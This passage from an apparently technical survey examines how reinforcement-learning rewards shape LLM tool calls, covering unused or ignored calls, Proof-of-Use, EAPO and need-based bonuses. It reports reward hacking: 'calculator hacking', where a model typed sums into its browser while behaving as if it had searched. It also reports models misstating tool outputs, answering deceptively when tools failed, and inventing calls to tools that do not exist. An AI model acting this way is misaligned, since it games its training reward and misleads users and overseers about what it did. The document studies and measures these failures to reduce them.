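*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an unused call. An agent has to say what material a glove in a photograph is made of. It writes a short Python program, runs it and answers, but the program only reloads and displays the original photograph. A second model, with no tools, answers correctly at the first attempt. The agent's tool log contains a valid call that ran without error but gave the model no new information. The models in the ToolsRL study that wrote their answers before calling a tool did much the same.

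### Why a tool bonus can reward ignoring the tool

In the running example, a direct answer is right 60% of the time and a tool call leads to a right answer 58% of the time early in training. But the model also has a third option. It can make a call, ignore whatever comes back, and give the answer it would have given anyway, which is right 60% of the time. These are the average rewards:

| Reward | Direct answer | Call, result used | Call, result ignored |
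|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Independent bonus of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Conditional bonus of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.638 | 0.66 |
| Gate that accepts any call | 0 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Under all three log-based rewards, the best choice is to call the tool and ignore the result. The bonus is the same whether or not the model uses the result, so only the reward for accuracy can train it to do so. But once the model's calls lead to right answers 82% of the time, using the result earns 0.92 under the independent bonus and ignoring it earns 0.70, so training favours use. On questions the model already answers correctly 95% of the time, the result adds very little, and the model can earn the bonus indefinitely for calls whose results it ignores.

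A stricter gate could require the answer to appear in a logged result. This would rule out the glove program, but not a search that returns what the model already knew.

### Tool-call hacking in research agents

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied this problem in agents that answer questions by searching several sources. Developers usually train such agents with a weighted sum of two rewards:

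$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first part of the reward checks that the tags and tool calls are well formed, and the second checks the final answer. The paper defines tool-call hacking as earning a high reward of this kind when the agent's reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. The definition excludes code and mathematics tools, because a wrong value or a crash is usually visible in the result. A retrieved passage affects the answer only through the model's reading of it, so the model can more easily ignore it without anyone noticing.

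Ma and colleagues describe agents that settle on a single tool or a fixed template of calls, whatever the question. They also describe agents whose reasoning or answer stays the same when the retrieved content changes in a way that should matter.

Their evidence comes mainly from DeepResearcher, an existing agent with a format and answer reward, which they retrained with an additional tool and called DeepResearcher+. It then made 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns titles and short snippets, and only 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages. Ma and colleagues track this with a normalised entropy:

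$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of calls to tool $i$ and $K$ is the number of tools. The value is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. If the remaining 2.2% of calls went to a third tool, DeepResearcher+ scores about 0.22.

An agent that calls only a few of its tools may still use the results, since snippets answer many simple questions. But the additional tool lowered DeepResearcher's accuracy on five of seven question sets, so the new pattern of tool use wasn't simply more efficient.

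For the second pattern, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. DeepResearcher continued as if the response contained the information it had searched for. This directly tests their definition. They say the behaviour was consistent across questions, but they give only one example and no rate.

### How *Proof-of-Use* rewards evidence

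Their remedy starts with the software giving every retrieved page or passage an identifier. Before it continues reasoning after a tool response, the model must state whether the response was helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the helpful items.

The first reward, $R_{\text{cite}}$, checks this statement. A step scores +1 if the statement is well formed, the cited identifiers exist, and the verdict matches the citations, meaning that "yes" cites at least one identifier and "no" cites none. Otherwise it scores −1. The rollout's score is the average over its steps, or 0 if it made no tool calls.

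The second reward, $R_{\text{pt}}$, tests whether the verdict depends on the content. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to "yes" after reading the real response, and $q'$ the probability after the software has altered it:

$$R_{\text{pt}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the model had answered "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if the model had answered "no"} \end{cases}$$

If the verdict was "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text. The model's reward is the resulting drop in its score, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7 and no change earns nothing. If the verdict was "no", the software replaces one retrieved item with a generated passage that looks relevant, and the model earns reward for becoming more favourable. The generated passage doesn't have to be true, so this half of the test could also teach a model to trust any passage that is on topic. In the main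 experiments, the software tests one step per rollout.

The third reward, $R_a$, concerns the final answer and mixes two scores. One judge rates how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and another rates whether the answer is correct:

$$R_a = \alpha\, R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\bar c$ is a running average of the agent's accuracy, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weighting changes. While accuracy is below the threshold, support counts for more than correctness. As accuracy rises, the weight moves to correctness. The total reward is the average of $R_{\text{cite}}$, $R_{\text{pt}}$ and $R_a$, or −1 if the basic format is broken.

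A made-up set of rollouts shows what this favours. Suppose that every citation is valid, and that the altered-content test gives 0.7 if the model reads the results and 0 if it doesn't:

| Rollout | Reward early on ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Reward later ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported by the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, supported by the evidence | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Right answer, results cited but ignored | 0.50 | 0.63 |
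| Right answer, no tool call | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Early in training, a wrong answer that follows from the evidence earns more reward than a right answer that doesn't, which gives the model a strong incentive to read the evidence. Later in training, the right answer earns slightly more. Throughout training, making a call, ignoring its result and citing valid identifiers earns 0.33 more than answering directly, because $R_{\text{cite}}$ checks whether an identifier exists, not whether the model read the passage.

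The reward also differs from the definition because the altered-content test measures the model's verdict on the evidence but doesn't rerun the rest of the rollout to see whether the answer changes. The support score doesn't show this either, since a passage can support an answer the model already knew.

### Did the new rewards help?

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked examples from GPT-5, then trained it with these rewards using GRPO. A language model judged its answers to 3,197 questions from seven sets. These are the averages of the seven scores:

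| Agent | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 41.9% |
| DeepResearcher+ (format and answer rewards) | 60.2% |
| DeepResearcher, without the additional tool | 61.8% |
| *Proof-of-Use* | 67.4% |

The new agent also handled unfamiliar tools better. On two sets of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score by 1.7 and 0.4 points, compared with 7.1 and 4.5 for DeepResearcher. The new agent's choice of tools was also more balanced, and it varied with the task.

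The comparison with DeepResearcher+ isn't perfectly matched, because the *Proof-of-Use* agent started with GPT-5's worked examples. Those examples can't explain the result by themselves, because the model did poorly with them alone, but they may have made the later training more effective. The missing comparison is with a model that starts from the same examples and then trains with ordinary format and answer rewards.

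Removing the support score from the reward also made training unstable, with frequent collapses late in the run. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. When Ma and colleagues corrupted a tool response as described above, their agent marked it as unhelpful and tried another tool. All of this suggests that the agent reads its results more carefully. To show how much less often it makes unused calls, they would have to corrupt the results in many rollouts and count how often each agent's answer changes.

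### Removing the call or its result

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind on two finished agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which both write Python to edit images or do calculations. They tested the agents on photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics.

They first compared each agent with the same agent under a prompt that forbade tools. On questions where the agents did call a tool, the outcomes were:

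| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Using tools corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. This small net effect is surprising because forbidding tools also disrupts an agent trained to rely on them.

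Guo and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on similar questions but without tool calls. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by this model or by DeepEyesV2 with tools forbidden. The figure for Thyme was 96.0%. These percentages somewhat overstate the overlap, because a lucky guess by either comparison model counts as a solution.

They then edited the agents' own rollouts. In one version, they kept the call, including its code, and replaced the returned result with an empty placeholder. In the other, they kept the result and deleted the call. The agent then continued to a final answer. DeepEyesV2 scored as follows on four of the tests:

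| Test | Full rollout | Call only | Result only | Tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in photographs) | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| TreeBench (photographs) | 41.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |

DeepEyesV2 scored 8.4 points higher on TreeBench with tools than without them, but 5.9 points of that gain remained when its tool calls returned nothing. What the tools returned mattered more on MathVerse, where blanking it lowered the score by 4.2 points, to slightly below the score without tools.

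Guo and colleagues also counted how often each edited version and the full rollout were both right or both wrong. For DeepEyesV2 on photographs, this agreement was 90.0% with the call alone, 82.8% with the result alone and 82.9% with tools forbidden. Agreement was also highest with the call alone on the other three kinds of task. They conclude that DeepEyesV2's behaviour depends more on the format of the call than on the result the tool returns.

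That conclusion needs some care because the call contains a program as well as a format, and writing out the steps of a calculation can help a model reason even if nothing runs the program. Deleting the call also leaves a result with no visible source, which may confuse the agent. This would explain why keeping only the result often did worse than using no tools.

Thyme showed the opposite pattern, with slightly closer agreement for the result alone, but its figures are weak evidence. The analysis of what each tool call contributed covered 28,144 rollouts from DeepEyesV2 and only 804 from Thyme. If this reflects how often the agents called their tools, most of Thyme's rollouts had nothing to delete, and both edited versions would match the originals almost automatically.

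The experiment shows that a log full of valid calls, even from an accurate agent, is weak evidence that the tools made it accurate. It tested already trained agents and didn't vary their rewards, so it can't show which kind of training produces calls whose results go unused.

### When a result that changes nothing is still useful

In the same study, a judge model sorted DeepEyesV2's calls by what they contributed, and people checked 40% of its labels. On text recognition, 63.6% of calls only confirmed what DeepEyesV2 had already concluded, compared with 56.6% on charts. On photographs, 63.7% of calls failed or contributed nothing.

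Checking an answer can be worthwhile even if the check usually confirms it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time before it checks. The check detects every error, and the model fixes half of them. Accuracy rises to 95%, but the check's result changes the answer in only 5% of rollouts. In the other 95%, blanking the result would make no difference, so the call would look unused.

Blanking a result therefore can't show whether the model is using the call to check its answer or just going through the steps. A better test is to replace the result with one that contradicts the model's answer. If the model has worked out 44 and the calculator returns 43, a model that is really checking will go back over its work. *Proof-of-Use* comes closer to this test by swapping supporting passages for unrelated ones, though it examines only the verdict.

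Judging by the outcome figures, useful checks by DeepEyesV2 and Thyme seem to have been too rare to affect overall results. The judge classed a call as a genuine contribution if it gave new and correct information that the model used. Even on questions with such calls, DeepEyesV2 answered 59.7% correctly when tools were forbidden, and Thyme answered 79.4%.

### A browser used as a calculator

Unused calls waste computation and can mislead a developer about why a model succeeds. They become a problem for users if the model also misdescribes them. OpenAI found a case, which it calls "calculator hacking", in GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model it had already released in ChatGPT. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

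OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes typing sums into the browser as reward hacking, and reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the deployments it studied. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model learned to invoke search "superficially". A reward that counts web calls without looking at the query would encourage this, because a sum is a valid call that is easy to make and almost never fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and lists it among deceptive behaviours.

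The behaviour continued in later models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed its last reply, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, they graded its actual replies in the same way. Two of the categories concern honesty about tools:

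| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating tool outputs or inventing tool-backed results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it roughly tripled. The prediction was off by a factor of 21, the largest of the 20 errors. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between their simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. The second forecast was very accurate, and it concerned a more common behaviour, which occurs in about one reply in 480.

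Both rates are low and depend on the grading model's judgement. They also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding business accounts, the developer interface and conversations with attached files. But they come from ordinary conversations with a widely used product, so even a low rate affects many people.

Models are less honest about their tools when the tools fail. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which questions require browsing but every call to the browser returns an error. GPT-5.1 Thinking responded deceptively 9.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 9.1%. The rate of deception of all kinds in real conversations fell much more between the two models, from 7.7% to 1.6%.

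### Calls to tools that don't exist

A model can also describe a tool call that it never made. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes this more likely, partly because OpenAI's o3 was reported to combine stronger reasoning with more hallucination. They wrote questions for 296 tools. A model could answer each question, such as one about the current time in a particular village, only by calling the right tool, which they withheld. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The honest response in both is to admit that the right tool is missing.

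A judge model counted how often the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools with GRPO in two ways, with and without a reasoning step before each call:

| Training | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
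| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The data, reward and settings were the same in both runs, so Yin and colleagues link most of the increase to reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning itself. But the last column shows that the model that reasoned also learned far more from the training, so the increase may instead depend on how much a model learns about calling tools. Comparing the two models at equal scores, using an early checkpoint from the reasoning run, would help separate these explanations.

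Two other results support their view. Training on school mathematics problems, without tools, also raised both failure rates. In Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off, switching it on raised the failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool. So not every model that reasons fails almost every time, as the trained model did.

The trained model also became better at real tool use, and its score on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. A developer who measured only successful calls would have seen steady improvement. Training the model on pairs of better and worse responses reduced the inventions but made it substantially less useful.

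Rewarding good calls may contribute to the problem if every training task comes with a suitable tool, because the model is then never rewarded for correctly choosing not to call one.

### What a tool log can prove

The log is excellent evidence against an invented call. If a model with no tools says that it looked up the time, the log is empty and the claim is false. For most other questions about a call, the developer needs something in addition to the log:

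| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the call run? | The log |
| Did the model report the result correctly? | The log and the model's response |
| Did the model describe the call honestly? | The logged request, the response, and a judgement about what the user would understand |
| Did the result affect the answer? | Further runs with the result removed or changed |
| Did the task need the tool? | Further runs without the tool |

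Calculator hacking belongs in the third row. A log that records only "browser call, successful" would not reveal it, but one that keeps the full request would show a sum where the user expected a search. The model's private reasoning can help a judge, though it may not be essential. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with public conversations, their estimates for misaligned behaviours were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

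The last two questions are harder because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a rollout gives the right answer after a search, and the model gives the same answer when the search result is blank. If the model can guess correctly 60% of the time, this will often happen even when the search determined the first answer. The developer therefore has to repeat the test several times for each question, which takes a lot of compute during training. *Proof-of-Use* reduces the compute needed by measuring how the probability of a single word changes instead of generating a new rollout.

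## How can training encourage only the calls a task needs?

A model needs a tool for a question if it answers correctly more often with the tool than without it. In the notation of the earlier examples, the need of a model $\pi$ on a question $x$ is

$$\text{need}(x, \pi) = p_1(x, \pi) - p_0(x, \pi)$$

Made-up figures for three questions show why both success rates matter:

| Question | Right without search | Right with search | Need |
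|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 99% | 98% | −0.01 |
| Who won yesterday's match? | 5% | 85% | +0.80 |
| Which of 20 numbers is a stranger thinking of? | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The questions about the match and the stranger's number are equally hard to answer without a search, but searching helps only with the match. A reward that encouraged calls on every hard question would also encourage useless searches for the stranger's number. F1 rewards and per-call penalties don't measure this difference either, and a flat bonus rewards a search equally on all three questions.

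### Measuring need before training

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, estimated need question by question before reinforcement learning began. Their 8-billion-parameter model answers questions about images and can call tools that read text, locate objects, count them or estimate depth. After training it on 4,057 worked examples, they froze it and sampled 16 answers to each question with tools disabled. If at most eight were right, they sampled eight more rollouts in which the model could choose whether to call a tool. The results determined a bonus $w$ for each question:

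| Result for the question | Bonus $w$ | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| With tools available, at least two right answers used a tool and at most one didn't | 0.5 | 8,460 |
| With tools available, exactly one right answer used a tool | 0.2 | 6,481 |
| Without tools, 9 to 15 of the 16 answers were right | 0 | 9,980 |

They dropped questions that the model always answered correctly without tools, and hard questions on which tools brought no clear benefit. The reward was then

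$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + w\,R_{\text{tool}} - 0.05\,\max(0,\ n-6)$$

where $n$ is the number of calls, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the answer is right, the model called a tool and no call failed. This is a conditional bonus whose size depends on the question. With $w = 0.5$ and calls that run properly, calling earns more than answering directly if $p_1$ is above two-thirds of $p_0$. With $w = 0$, it must be above $p_0$ itself.

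Without any bonus, tool calls fell to zero. With a flat bonus of 0.2 on every question, the model kept calling tools but was less accurate than with the need-based bonus on all nine benchmarks. On V*, which tests small details in photographs, the flat bonus scored 77.0% and the need-based bonus 85.9%. The need-based bonus averages about 0.22 per question, almost the same as the flat one, so the difference probably comes from which questions earn the bonus. But on one set of real-world scenes, the model trained with the flat bonus scored 50.6%, down from 54.4% before reinforcement learning, and wasted calls alone seem unlikely to explain that drop.

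Lucky guesses can also get a question labeled as needing tools. Suppose the model can only guess at a four-option question and calls a tool in all eight rollouts. It will get at least two right about 63% of the time, and the question will then receive the largest bonus. Mao and colleagues argue that a model with no reward for calling tools would answer directly if it could. But the model has just learned from examples that often use tools, so it may call one anyway. Comparing its success rate with tools to its rate over the 16 answers without them would catch many of these errors.

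The measurement took about 518,000 rollouts for the questions that were kept, compared with about 184,000 for the reinforcement learning, although most of the measurement rollouts used no tools.

### Comparing rollouts during training

A cheaper approach is to include the comparison in each training group. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, trained models that can search Wikipedia and run Python. Their method, EAPO, samples 16 rollouts per question and forbids tools in at least two of them. It then multiplies the reward of each tool-using rollout by

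$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c - c_{\min})}$$

where $c$ is its number of calls, $d$ is the share of the group's answers that are wrong, and $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any right rollout. Rollouts without calls keep their full reward. If at least one direct answer is right, a right answer with calls earns:

| Right answers in the group | With one call | With three calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
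| 8 of 16 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 2 of 16 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Calls therefore reduce the reward a lot on easy questions and only a little on hard ones. If the only successful rollouts are ones that call tools, the one with the fewest calls keeps its full reward.

These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with F1 here measuring the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference:

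| | GRPO | EAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| Mathematics, calls per question | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Factual questions, F1 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Factual questions, calls per question | 2.87 | 2.08 |

All of the reduction came from factual questions. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model already answered 90.2% correctly without tools, yet the EAPO model still made 1.01 calls per question. It learned to make fewer repeated searches but not to answer easy problems without the tool. One possible reason is that the tool-free rollouts use a prompt that forbids tools, so the model may learn to answer directly only when it sees that prompt.

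EAPO's accuracy gains come from both the call discount and the extra weight it gives some tokens according to the model's confidence. Removing the discount raised calls on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2. Removing the extra weighting lowered F1 almost as much, to 51.4.

EAPO requires no annotations or judge, and Chen and colleagues found that it learned about as fast as other methods with the same number of rollouts. But two tool-free rollouts are a very small sample. Suppose that 14 tool rollouts each make one call and are all correct, while one of the two direct answers is a lucky guess and the other is wrong. The tool has raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. But EAPO calculates $d$ from all 16 rollouts, so the tool's success makes the question look easy. The lucky guess gets a reward of 1 and each tool rollout gets 0.41.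 With GRPO's formula, the correct tool rollouts each get an advantage of −0.06, while the two direct answers average +0.45.

### Rewarding the evidence a question requires

Success rates show whether tools help with a question, but not which calls in a rollout were useful. *Making Every Tool Call Count*, whose reward halved the number of calls in an experiment described earlier, addresses this by listing the evidence each question requires. Its system can crop images and search by image or text.

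A larger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reads the agent's early rollouts and writes a path of necessary steps. Each step names a goal, a suitable tool and the information that the agent must obtain. For a question about when a game comes out on Nintendo Switch, the path might contain one step: search for the release date and find that it is November 19, 2024. During training, a judge model checks whether each call pursues an unfinished goal and whether the agent's next passage of reasoning contains the required information. The reward, called NTEP-R, is

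$$R_{\text{path}} = \frac{0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in the path, $H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of required facts obtained, and $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of goals pursued. $M$ counts calls that match no goal, and $D$ counts repeated attempts at the same goal. The total reward adds half of $R_{\text{path}}$ to the rewards for the answer and its format.

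One successful search for the release date earns a path reward of 1, while nine searches for the same date earn 0.2 if the last eight count as repeats. A second attempt after a failed search subtracts 0.1 from the reward but adds 0.7 if it works, so it raises the expected reward if its chance of success is above one in seven.

The reward for obtaining information was essential. A version that rewarded only the pursuit of goals, without the information reward or the penalty for repeats, averaged 5.36 calls per question. Its accuracy on search questions was 34.6%, compared with 59.4% for the full reward. During training, its reward for tool use kept rising while its reward for right answers fell. Its searches could earn reward even if the model ignored the results, like the unused calls that *Proof-of-Use* targets.

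A judge also labelled the calls in 300 rollouts from each of two other versions:

| Label | Full reward | No penalty for repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and used | 78.8% | 60.2% |
| Redundant | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Off-goal | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Wrong tool | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Evidence returned but unused | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The penalty for repeats removed most redundant calls, but choosing the wrong tool remained the most common error. People who checked 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with 97% of them.

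The final agent, trained only on search tasks, also took the tests without tools. This comparison comes close to the definition of need:

| Test | Without tools | With tools | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch (questions that require a search) | 14.6% | 63.7% | 1.70 |
| HR-Bench 4K (details in large images) | 79.4% | 81.2% | 1.10 |

On HR-Bench 4K, using tools corrected 44 of 500 answers and made 35 correct ones wrong, yet the agent used tools about once per question. It had no zoom tool during this training, so it couldn't learn from the reward when to zoom. It had learned to search selectively, but it didn't fully apply that selectiveness to a new tool.

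The method requires a path for every training question and several judgements for every call. The larger model that writes the paths also limits their quality. For 38% of the 7,774 questions in the original training set, that model had to work out the missing steps from a failed rollout, which is harder than removing unnecessary steps from a successful one.

### Asking the model to do without a call

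In *AdaVDR*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test whether a call is needed by skipping it and asking the model for the same information. Their 9-billion-parameter agent answers questions that combine a video with information from the web. It can find the relevant part of the video, crop a frame, search by image or text, and open web pages.

A call earns credit only if it helps obtain a correct clue that the agent didn't already have. The credit is 1 if the current model can't supply the information without the call and 0.5 if it can. For example, if the agent used an image search to identify a person, the training software gives the current model the full video and asks it who the person is. It repeats these tests throughout training to keep up with changes in the model's ability.

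The researchers compared this with a version that gave full credit in both cases:

| Benchmark | Measure | Full credit for both | Half credit for avoidable calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDR | Accuracy | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| VideoDR | Redundant calls | 45.4% | 23.8% |
| VDR-EE | Accuracy | 52.0% | 55.2% |
| VDR-EE | Redundant calls | 46.8% | 25.5% |

The evidence that redundant calls fell is partly circular, because the researchers identified these calls with much the same test they used in training. The rise in accuracy is more independent evidence, although VideoDR has only 100 questions. Accuracy on VideoDR also varied with the credit for avoidable calls, from 64% with a credit of 0.4 to 62% with 0.6.

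The method reduces the incentive for unnecessary calls but doesn't penalize them. The software scales the credits without subtracting their average, so training encourages even an avoidable call if it finds a correct clue. This part of the reward neither encourages nor discourages calls that find nothing. The trained agent averaged 11.67 turns per question on VideoDR, up from 10.18 before reinforcement learning.

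Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm that an unreliable tool can do. They measure prediction loss as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{tool}} - \text{loss}_{\text{direct}} \ \ge\ 2\epsilon\delta^2 - \Gamma - \xi$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tool's error rate and $\delta$ measures how far its errors distort the model's predictions. $\Gamma$ is the useful information in the input that the model has missed, and $\xi$ is the error in its predictions without the tool. If the right-hand side is positive, the tool makes predictions worse on average. This is most likely when the tool is unreliable and the model already interprets the video well without it. A negative right-hand side doesn't prove that the tool helps, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

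This takes considerable extra work. Every training question needs a list of correct clues, and the current model must answer additional questions for each group and often for individual rollouts. A lucky guess in one of these tests can also make a useful call look avoidable.

### Calls triggered by the wrong cue

A model can learn to call a tool on the right training questions for the wrong reason. *Spurious Tool Use* shows this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In one run, the researchers added a meaningless tag that looked like a web-index reference to every factual question. They then put the same tag on mathematics problems.

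The tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder mathematics. A final-answer reward does little to prevent these extra searches, because the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly.

Tags that suggested programming had no comparable effect when the researchers added them to the mathematics problems. During training, the model had improved a lot on the factual questions but barely on mathematics. The researchers conclude that such shortcuts form when a model has learned to use the associated tool well. When they put programming tags on the factual questions instead, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the tag matters too.

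Their remedy subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every call that a judge model considers unnecessary. It reduced searches on mathematics problems to 0.3% or less, with or without the tag, and raised accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index tag from 83.0% to 92.8%. But the tests of this reward cover only mathematics, where the model should almost never search, so they don't show whether the model continued to search on factual questions. Each condition was also run only once, for 30 training steps.

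The judge has to assess every call. Its test for need is whether a "competent model" could answer without the tool, whereas the definition above depends on what the model being trained can do. The judge also classes double-checking as unnecessary, so it would penalize a useful check of an uncertain calculation.

Labels based on measured need could create similar shortcuts. In *ToolVision*, 578 of the 846 questions from one counting dataset received the largest bonus, compared with 71 of the 1,037 questions about school science diagrams. A model could learn to recognise a dataset's style instead of judging what each question requires. Testing the model on easy counting questions and unusually difficult diagrams would help reveal this.

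### Charging more for unchecked mistakes

Sometimes a developer can't compare attempts with and without a tool. In *VeriCUA*, a judge can request an inspection of a computer before deciding whether an agent completed its task. The judge gets only one attempt because an inspection may change the computer's state, and repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce the original state.

As described earlier, a right verdict earns 1.0 without an inspection and 0.7 with one, while a wrong verdict earns −0.7 and −0.3. If an inspection leads to a right verdict with probability $p_1$, skipping it earns more when

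$$p_0 > \frac{p_1 + 0.4}{1.7}$$

When $p_1$ is 0.9, as before, the threshold is 76%, so the reward still discourages an inspection that would raise accuracy from 80% to 90%. The harsher penalty for unchecked mistakes raises the threshold more when inspections are less reliable. If every wrong verdict earned −0.7, the threshold would fall from 76% to 74% when $p_1$ is 0.9, and from 59% to 49% when it is 0.6.

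Training a 4-billion-parameter judge this way raised its average agreement with the true outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1% across three test environments. The trained judge outperformed GPT-5.4, which scored 68.7% with example verdicts in its prompt. Its inspections used 48–60% fewer tokens. The judge learned to look for decisive evidence. For example, if every slide in a presentation must have notes, it can look for one slide without them instead of comparing every slide.

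The improvement reflects all of the training, including worked examples from a larger model, so it doesn't show how much the unequal penalties contributed. The developer also needs a program that determines the true outcome of each training task. The reward deducts the same amount for an inspection on every task, even though the consequences of a mistake may differ.

### Leaving the final-answer reward alone

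Changing the worked examples before reinforcement learning can also affect whether tool use survives. *PRIOR* fine-tuned the same image model on three sets of 2,000 examples. Each set contained the same 500 examples without tools, but the others made one call, two or three calls, or at least four. The researchers then trained all three models with the same final-answer reward and tested them on five benchmarks:

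| Calls in each tool example | Accuracy before, tools available | Accuracy before, tools removed | Tool-use rate, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.3% | 59.7% | 68% to 75% |
| Two or three | 47.4% | 62.1% | 59% to 21% |
| Four or more | 43.5% | 63.5% | 51% to 5% |

Unlike the earlier experiments, this comparison measures the same model with and without tools before reinforcement learning. Assuming each model's direct answers were equally accurate whether or not tools were available, the models' tool rollouts were right about 59%, 37% and 24% of the time, from the top row to the bottom. Tool use fell most where calls lowered accuracy the most.

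This agrees with the paper's theoretical analysis. In an idealized version of the training, the tool-use rate $q$ changes at a speed of $q(1-q)(p_1-p_0)$, the same expression as the gradient in the second section.

But a model may keep calling tools it doesn't need. After reinforcement learning, the model in the top row used tools in 75% of rollouts, but its accuracy was 67.7% with and without them. It kept calling tools because the calls no longer lowered its accuracy.

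The researchers suspect that the number of calls matters less than the reasoning before each one, which averaged 623 tokens in the one-call examples and 161 in those with at least four. Among the examples with at least four calls, they kept those with the most reasoning before each call. This selection, which contained about a quarter of the original text, improved accuracy on all five benchmarks after reinforcement learning without consistently making calls more common. Selecting examples this way adds no rollouts or judge calls and can make tool use more reliable, but the reward still provides no direct incentive to skip unnecessary calls that do no harm.

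In *ToolVision*, the choice of reward mattered more than the quality of the worked examples. Training on ordinary examples from a larger model, then with the need-based bonus, gave 83.8% on V*, close to the complete method's 85.9%. Training on better examples, then with the flat bonus, gave only 77.0%.

Another approach is to give tool calls more chances to succeed. Kang and colleagues' models used tools in only 20–35% of rollouts during GRPO training. Their method, Agent Explorative Policy Optimization, resamples tool calls. If a tool rollout succeeds 20% of the time, two rollouts both fail 64% of the time, but six all fail only 26% of the time, so a larger sample is much more likely to contain a success that training can reinforce. Resampling requires more generation and more tool use. The extra samples give a better estimate of whether calls help, but a final-answer reward will still discourage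 calls if they remain less accurate than direct answers.

### Need changes as the model learns

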